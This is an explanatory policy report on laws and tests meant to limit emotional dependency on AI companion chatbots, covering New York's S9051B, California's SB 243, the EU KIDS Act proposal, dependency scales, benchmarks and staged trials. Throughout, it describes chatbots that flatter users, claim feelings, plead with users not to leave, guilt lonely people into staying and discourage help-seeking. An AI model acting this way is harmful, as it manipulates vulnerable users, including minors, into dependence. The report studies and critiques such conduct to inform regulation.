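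Under New York's 2025 law, companies must give adult users the notice at the start of a session and every three hours after that, or risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A company that gives the notice can still design its chatbot to make a lonely user feel guilty for going to bed.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first of these laws to include protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It also lets people injured by a violation sue, so families can act when a regulator does not. But they can sue only over the duties in the law, which mainly concern disclosure, crisis procedures and safeguards for users the company knows to be minors.

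Ten of the twelve laws impose extra duties on companies when users are minors. Companies must generally take "reasonable measures" to block sexually explicit content, avoid manipulative rewards such as points, and prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. They must also generally give parents control over privacy and screen time.

Most of these laws apply to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship across several conversations. But Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which seems to include general-purpose assistants. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt bots for business or other narrow uses.

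The laws also differ in how much a company must find out about its users' ages. Most of the duties towards minors apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under age, which gives companies some reason not to check closely. Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age. Georgia does too, but only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach features that can produce sexually explicit content.

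Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Suppose a company tests its bot, filters out nearly every prohibited reply, and finds that one still gets through in every 5,000 conversations. In most states, the testing and filtering would be good evidence that the company took reasonable measures, but in Connecticut the test results could show that it knew its bot was capable of prohibited replies.

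A company would gain little by not testing, because published research already makes many of these harms foreseeable. But taken literally, the legal standard might exclude minors from almost every chatbot, since a language model can produce nearly anything under some prompt. Courts may need to read "capable" as covering only what a child could plausibly encounter.

Detailed rules could answer some of these questions. Colorado's attorney general released draft rules for the state's law on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect that the draft may shape enforcement.

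### New York's twelve restricted features

New York went much further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) restricts twelve kinds of feature for minors from 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not:

1. suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
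3. present personal opinions or make emotional appeals
4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
5. ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or comment on them beyond a direct response
6. use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
7. deceive minors about being a machine that cannot feel
8. simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general prohibits by regulation
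9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help
11. put engagement ahead of its own safety rules
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The law covers any generative AI that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to both ChatGPT and Replika. It exempts customer service and internal business tools. It also exempts research and technical assistance tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

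A company can offer the restricted features only to users it has determined to be adults. It cannot rely on a user typing in an adult's date of birth, but it can accept a user's word that they are a minor. It must offer at least one way to prove age that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Adults in New York will therefore get the child's version until they prove their age, so the law affects their privacy even though it does not aim to protect them.

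Some of the twelve bans are easy to defend, such as those on encouraging secrecy and on emotional appeals. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when a young user leaves.

The ban on personal opinions is much harder to justify. If a 16-year-old asks which of two opening paragraphs is stronger, "I prefer the second" might break the law while "the second is clearer" might not, even though neither reply is likely to make her dependent.

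Encouragement is harder to classify. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be support or prohibited flattery, and the law does not define sycophancy. One California State Assembly bill analysis defines it more narrowly, based on whether the primary purpose is to validate the user.

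The fifth restriction could interfere with safety. If a 14-year-old writes that she has given away her favourite things, a counsellor would ask how she is feeling, because this can be a warning sign of suicide. A chatbot that asked the same question might violate the restriction by bringing up her emotions unprompted. New York's earlier law still requires AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, but she has not expressed any.

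Supporters include Common Sense Media, which called the bill "a model for other states to follow" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Business Council of New York State said the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that it could restrict tutoring and homework help and that its vague wording raises free-speech concerns.

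The Business Council overstates the law, which bans certain features but lets minors use chatbots without them. Some companies may still decide that it is cheaper to keep minors out. The law applies to what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Even the balanced instructions that Pulipaka and colleagues tested did not remove sycophancy entirely. If each flattering reply counted as a violation, 1,000 of them could cost a company $25 million.

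Only the attorney general can enforce the law. As introduced, the bill also let affected users sue, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Dropping that provision makes lawsuits over a single clumsy sentence less likely, since a public official can concentrate on products that routinely break the rules. By contrast, Brinsa reports that California's newer chatbot law, SB 1119, generally requires "reasonable measures", along with risk assessments and independent audits, so a company can defend itself by showing how it tried to prevent harm.

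### Should a chatbot forget what a child tells it?

Both New York's law and the EU proposal limit memory. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, a chatbot could not by default use information from a minor's earlier conversations. The proposal's reasons are that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion that brings up yesterday's argument can also seem more like someone who knows the child.

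One objection is that forgetting can be dangerous. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday night that he has thought about killing himself, and on Tuesday he asks how many painkillers are in a standard packet. If the chatbot has forgotten Monday's conversation, it may miss the danger and give him a number.

The KIDS Act addresses this with an exception that lets a chatbot use earlier information where safety requires it, but New York's law has no such exception. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example, which Brinsa also reports, of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Under New York's law, the chatbot might not be allowed to warn her. The law restricts using the information but does not ban storing it, so a company could have her allergy on record and still be unable to act on it.

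The twelve-hour limit does not help much either, because the ban also applies to anything from a previous session, and the law does not define a session. If the boy closes the app and returns an hour later, the ban may already cover his earlier message.

Under the European exception, a company has to keep and examine what children say, including much that turns out to be irrelevant, to know which facts matter for safety. This weakens the privacy argument for the limit. The attachment argument was already fairly weak, since memory had little effect on attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

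Legislators could restrict how a chatbot uses a memory rather than how old the memory can be. The chatbot could then use what the boy disclosed on Monday to withhold dangerous information on Tuesday and direct him to help, but not to tell him that it had been thinking about him all day. Users could also have more control over what a chatbot remembers. Another California State Assembly bill analysis defines an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours.

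### Federal bills and plans elsewhere

Members of the US Congress have proposed several laws on chatbots and children, but none appears to have passed.

- The GUARD Act, as introduced, would have banned AI companions for minors. The text published by the U.S. Congress shows that the Senate Judiciary Committee has since amended it.
- The CHATBOT Act relies on parental controls. Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced it on 28 April 2026, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.
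- The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Curtis and Schiff, would require safe design, parental settings and independent audits, and would ban advertising targeted at children.
- The CHAT Act defines a companion chatbot by what it mainly exists to do, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). That would probably leave out general-purpose assistants.

The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the *CHATBOT Act* (2026) lists emotional dependency among the alleged harms that justify the bill. ITIF considers the bill flawed but agrees with its emphasis on parents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposes the bill, and its main objection is the title of its article by Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. A parent who trusts a 17-year-old to use a chatbot privately might not want the law to require supervision.

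These bills say little about adults. Another bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, states in its findings that compulsive use may pose risks for all users but then focuses on minors, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress.

Britain plans to keep under-18s away from "romantic companion" chatbots. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) thinks this misses the main problem, because teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant. According to the law firm CMS, a government progress statement focuses on features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Teenagers could still use mainstream assistants that lack those features, and critics point out that a companion can foster dependency without any sexual content.

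Australia's government has proposed the opposite emphasis, banning chatbots meant to create "emotional intimacy". TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics call the plan "Orwellian". Emotional intimacy is closer to the source of dependency than sex is, but many people also want it from a conversation that helps them.

### Fines and complaints so far

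In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for breaching EU privacy law. This is the best-known fine against an AI companion company, but it was not for making users dependent. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that one ground was inadequate age checks. Privacy law was useful because it already existed and the breach was fairly easy to prove. But a companion with perfect age checks and a lawful privacy policy could still encourage dependency, for example by telling an adult user every night that it needs her.

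In January 2025, advocacy groups addressed dependency more directly in a 67-page complaint against Replika to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They alleged that Replika used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices towards adults as well as children, so it doesn't need a new law on AI companions. However, a complaint is only a request for action, and the FTC has not announced a ruling on this one.

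In September 2025 the FTC opened a broader inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The order gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It could still be valuable because companies know things that outside researchers mostly don't, such as how often users try to leave, come back or talk through the night.

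### How the laws treat the same companion

| Law | Who and what it covers | What triggers a duty | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures (in force) | All users of continuous emotional interaction services | Inducing dependence, signs of overdependence, two hours' use, a request to leave | Protected, but free to have virtual partners |
| EU, AI Act Article 5 (in force) | Everyone, any AI system | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Protected |
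| EU, KIDS Act Article 14 (proposed) | Minors, companions and general chatbots | A simulated relationship likely to create dependency | Not covered |
| California, SB 243 (in force) | All users of companion chatbots, with more for known minors | Use of the chatbot, talk of suicide, knowledge that a user is a minor | Disclosure, crisis procedure, right to sue |
| Connecticut (from 2027) | Mainly minors, any bot that simulates conversation | Reasonably foreseeable capability of listed harms | Disclosure and crisis procedure |
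| New York, 2025 law (in force) | All users of AI companions | Start of a session, every three hours, talk of suicide | Same as minors |
| New York, S9051B (from 1 January 2027) | Minors and anyone not shown to be an adult, most chatbots | A restricted feature at any point | Exempt once they prove their age |

Suppose an AI companion tells a 15-year-old girl every evening for three months, "I missed you. Nobody understands you like I do." S9051B would prohibit the first message because it claims a feeling and implies a relationship. Under the KIDS Act, a regulator would look at the whole design and probably object to it. In China, the companion would be unlawful from the start if it played her boyfriend or brother. Under California's SB 243 alone, the messages could be lawful if the company met its duties on disclosure, crisis procedures and safeguards for minors.

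If the user is 30, far fewer rules apply. China still forbids inducing dependence, but the EU's AI Act applies only if significant harm is likely, and New York allows the messages once he has proved his age. This is a large gap, since much of the evidence that AI can make people lonelier or distort their judgement comes from adults. Regulators could narrow it without banning companions for adults by prohibiting a few practices for everyone, such as obstructing users who try to leave and discouraging them from seeking help.

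Most of these rules would also give the widower and the student described at the beginning the same notices and restrictions. The main exception is China's requirement that companies respond to signs of overdependence. To comply, a company would have to recognise that the student needs a warning and the widower does not.

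## How could a regulator or company test for dependency?

No test can yet show reliably that a particular person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Checking what a product does is easier, such as whether its messages include pleas to stay, and a company can run experiments to learn whether a new version leaves its users worse off. The hardest cases to assess are products that do nothing obviously wrong and users who do nothing more than come back every night.

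### Five kinds of test

A regulator could judge a product by its purpose, its features, its likely effect on users, how people use it, or what its developer intended.

| Test | Evidence it needs | What it misses | Harmless conduct it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Marketing and app store descriptions | General-purpose assistants that people use as confidants | Companions that do their users good |
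| Listed features | Test conversations | Tactics not on the list, and reliance that grows out of kind replies | A character in a story who says "I missed you" |
| Likely effect | Trials, or research on similar products | Harm to a small group, which averages can hide | Products that people would miss because they help |
| Patterns of use | Logs, questionnaires or the conversations themselves | People who never mention what they have given up | Heavy use during exams or after a death |
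| Developer's intent | Internal messages, sales targets and training instructions | Dependency that arises by accident | An ordinary wish to make something people return to |

A purpose test is the easiest to apply, but companies can avoid it by relabelling a product, as they can with wellness apps. A list of features gives companies the clearest warning, because two inspectors who read the same transcript will usually agree on whether a chatbot said it missed someone. They will agree less often on whether a design is likely to make people dependent, though that question is closer to the harm a regulator wants to prevent.

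Intent is more useful for setting penalties than for finding harm. A manager's email asking for a chatbot that makes users feel guiltier about saying goodbye would justify a larger fine, but users are no better off if the chatbot learned to do this in training without anyone asking for it.

### Three products

Suppose a regulator applies all five tests to three invented products. The first, a maths tutoring app, tells a pupil, "You kept at it, well done." The second, a companion app, tells its user, "I missed you, don't go yet." The third is a general-purpose assistant. Every night at eleven, a 50-year-old man who lives alone tells it about his day. It replies kindly, doesn't claim to have feelings, and says good night when he does.

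| Test | Tutor | Companion | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Passes | Fails, as would every other companion | Passes |
| Listed features | Passes, unless the list bans praise | Fails for claiming a feeling and delaying an exit | Passes |
| Likely effect | Passes, since it praises work on a task that ends | Probably fails, though nobody has run a long trial | Probably passes for most users |
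| Patterns of use | May flag a pupil who revises every night | Flags some users, after they have come to rely on it | Flags the man, rightly or wrongly |
| Developer's intent | Passes, unless a target for daily use looks suspicious | Fails only if records show that the company wanted this effect | Passes |

An inspector with a short list of features could tell the tutor from the companion in an afternoon. The assistant is much harder to judge because the answer depends on how the man is doing. Nothing is wrong if he sleeps well afterwards and sees his brother on Sundays, but the same conversations may be harming him if he has stopped answering his brother's calls.

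As with the widower and the student, his logs would look alike in both cases. Similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a central role in managing someone's emotions, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. A company can use a pattern such as nightly conversations to decide whom to ask, but not to decide who is dependent. The assistant might say, "We've talked most nights this month. Is it helping?" If the man says yes, it should probably not press him further.

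### What questionnaires measure

Researchers have written many questionnaires about dependence on AI, but most do not separate dependency from attachment or from ordinary reliance. One of the better ones, the LLM-D12, has six statements about relying on a model for tasks and decisions and six about relationships, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion."

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spanish translation of a dependency questionnaire on 386 people in Spain who used a model almost daily or felt dependent on one. The answers fell into the two intended groups, as they had in the English and Arabic versions. People with higher scores also scored higher on a test of internet addiction.

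Psychologists usually call a scale validated when its statements belong together and its scores relate sensibly to other questionnaires. That doesn't mean anyone has compared the scores with a clinician's judgement or checked whether high scorers later came to harm. The widower from the beginning would probably score high on the relationship half, since he confides in his chatbot and treats it as company. The researchers say that dependency in their sense need not be a problem.

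Other scales measure harm more directly. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 20 items on loss of control, withdrawal, mood changes and negative effects on the user's life. These items are closer to emotional dependency, but the researchers developed them with Chinese college students, and a retired man might answer quite differently. Another scale has eight items and no clinical cut-off score for dependence, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*.

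Many studies use weaker measures. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* reviewed 37 studies, and only five of them set out to validate a new scale. One of the others borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another added up answers to "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", so a happy user and a miserable one could get the same total.

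A regulator should not base a legal limit on any of these scores. They are more useful for comparing large groups, especially alongside plain questions about whether people have tried and failed to cut down their use, how they sleep and whom they have seen this week.

### Early signals

If companies could predict who will develop problematic (uncontrolled and disruptive) AI use, they could offer help sooner. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults about such use, a year after asking them why they used AI.

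People with stronger motives for using AI reported more problematic use a year later, whether they wanted company, escape, entertainment or practical help. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties statistically accounted for about 60% of this link, while frequency of use accounted for 18%. Suh and colleagues conclude that companies should watch for a shift towards emotional use instead of counting hours.

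The conclusion is plausible, but the study supports it less strongly than those percentages suggest. The researchers measured emotional use only at the end, when they also measured problematic use, so they could not observe a drift. The original questionnaire on problematic use also includes a question about whether people turn to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. If the researchers kept that question, people who used AI to manage their feelings would have scored higher almost by definition. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the study mostly explains small differences among people who were fine.

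The study offers a little evidence on whether problematic use is just a symptom of loneliness. Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), but people with more problematic use were lonelier at the time (0.29). This is consistent with the use coming first, or with a later event causing both. However, 114 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of earlier loneliness, and those who had dropped out were more likely to have a mental health condition.

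Other studies also suggest that time spent with AI is a poor signal of dependency. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), the strength of a person's bond with AI correlated more closely with the share of their conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with the time they spent using it each day (0.27). But people with stronger bonds were also more likely to say that AI helped them flourish, so a company that flagged emotional conversations would flag many satisfied users.

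Milton and colleagues found that young adults who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often than others, typically several times a day, and were more likely to say their use had increased a lot. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. The dependent users mostly described relying on chatbots for tasks, but the result still raises doubts about laws that require a reminder after two or three hours of continuous use.

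### Benchmarks for chatbots

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tests that researchers run on many models. It is well suited to checking for listed features because it measures how a chatbot behaves and doesn't require anyone to diagnose a user.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests models with 368 messages written to resemble those people send to AI companions, and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested, which are now old. The test also covers only single replies, and "I'm always here if you want to talk" may be kind on one bad evening but unhelpful by the sixtieth.

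*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in conversations of up to six exchanges. One AI played the user and another judged the transcripts. In the part of the test about emotional dependence, the models showed desirable behaviour, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, in 63% of the relevant conversations, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 35%.

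Some individual results look alarming, but the simulated users were trying to make the models fail, and reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of a sample. The models avoided inviting the user to come back in only 1.7% of the conversations that tested for this. They avoided pet names and endearments in 13%. The rule against inviting people back may also forbid remarks like "Let me know how the interview goes", which a good friend or doctor might make.

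The models showed the desirable behaviours less often with simulated teenagers (59%) than with adults (67%). The difference is only about seven conversations out of 90, so a larger test is needed to confirm it.

Benchmarks can also show when an engaging product gives poor support. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to separate useful support from a performance of warmth. Models built for role play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive.

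A test of six exchanges is still much shorter than six months of use, so a company could send the same simulated user back for 60 sessions, with the chatbot's memory switched on, and check whether the chatbot becomes more possessive or mentions other people less. This would show how the chatbot changes over time, but not how a person would respond, since a simulated user can't lose sleep or friends.

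### Company figures

In the best-known company estimate, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is 1,500 of every million weekly users. If ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day, as it did in June 2025, about 780,000 of them would show these signs.

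Other researchers report far higher figures, mainly because they count different things in different groups.

| Source | Who | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Signs of heightened attachment in conversations | 0.15% |
| Suh and colleagues | 114 American adults | An average above the midpoint for problematic use | 6% |
| Milton and colleagues | 290 regular users aged 18 to 25 | Calling oneself dependent on AI | 26% |
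| Nguyen and colleagues | 114 donated companion conversations | At least one possible sign of overreliance | 63% |

None of these figures is the true rate of emotional dependency. OpenAI's figure leaves out dependent people who never show it in a conversation, and it probably includes some people who are merely affectionate. The 63% is high partly because the researchers' list of signs includes sharing private details and treating the AI as a companion, which together made up 62% of the signs they found.

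OpenAI also reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that, on a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 98% for the October version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies, a smaller improvement. Across the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

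These scores measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether fewer users became dependent. A regulator could learn more by requiring large companies to publish the same measure every year, with a fixed definition and an estimate of how many users were wrongly flagged.

### False alarms and privacy

A company has to look at users' conversations to find individuals at risk. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether software could do this. They defined 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the AI judge one's feelings or calling it irreplaceable, and separately listed 35 kinds of harm. Human annotators labelled the conversations, and the researchers then asked three open models to find the same behaviours.

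The models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. They missed every example of people returning compulsively or saying they no longer need to talk to other people. These two behaviours are among the closest to dependency. They were also the rarest, with only six examples between them, and software that reads one conversation at a time has little chance of detecting that someone keeps coming back.

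The results would also look worse in ordinary use, because most of the behaviours are much rarer there than in the tests. One in five messages in each test contained the behaviour in question, whereas claims that the AI is uniquely important, for example, appeared in about one in 800 of the users' messages.

Testing for a rare problem produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are dependent, and software flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 dependent people and about 10,000 others, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

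A false alarm can do harm if the company reacts too strongly. The man who talks to his assistant at eleven might not mind being asked whether it helps, but a sudden block could take away his only conversation of the day. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should need stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

Monitoring also creates a record of which users are lonely and attached, which a company could use to sell them subscriptions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies might use such signals to increase engagement. A law that requires monitoring should therefore forbid any commercial use of the results, limit how long companies keep them and let users see their own. Software that runs on the user's phone could reduce the risk further by offering a private check-in without sending the results to the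 company. That would work less well for a child in danger, who may need an adult to know.

Companies can already track some risks across conversations. OpenAI uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time, but it limits them to self-harm and harm to others. Extending them to emotional reliance would be harder to justify, because the danger is usually less urgent and the evidence much less certain.

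### A staged trial

A company can test a product on volunteers in stages and learn a lot without monitoring every user. Even informal tests can reveal warning signs. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, when OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice in 2024, the testers thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, and that autumn it ran the 28-day trial with MIT.

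A more thorough process might have four stages:

1. **Simulation.** Before release, the company runs hundreds of simulated users through dozens of sessions each. Some try to leave, some return after a week away, and some say that their friends are worried. If the chatbot pleads with them or discourages them from listening to friends, the company fixes it before any real person uses it.
2. **A small trial.** Several hundred adults who already use AI for emotional support get either the new version or the current one, at random, for eight weeks. They use it as much as they like, and a clinician is available to anyone who becomes distressed.
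3. **A partial release.** The company gives the new version to a random share of its users and keeps the others on the old one for six months. Volunteers from both groups report on their sleep, their mood, how often they see people and whether they have tried and failed to cut down.
4. **Follow-up.** After full release, the company surveys a new random sample every year and lets outside researchers check the results.

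Because chance decides who gets which version, lonely people's heavier use of chatbots should not distort the comparison.

The partial release is necessary because a small trial would miss rare harms. If a new version raised the share of dependent users from 1% to 1.5%, researchers would need roughly 7,700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A large company could recruit that many volunteers in days. Small companies that build on the same model could share a trial, though each would still have to test its own characters and notifications.

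Some volunteers in the partial release could also stop using the chatbot for two weeks. The widower might miss it and sleep badly, while the student might start going to bed on time and answering friends again. Both might be upset for the first few days, so the researchers should give more weight to the second week.

The company and the regulator should agree before the trial on what result would stop the release. A rise in failed attempts to cut down, with no improvement in mood, sleep or social life, should be enough to stop it, but a rise in attachment alone should not. If the company then withdraws the new version, it should warn the people using it and let them keep their conversations. Even a successful trial with adults would not show that the product is safe for children, who would need a separate trial with their guardians' consent.
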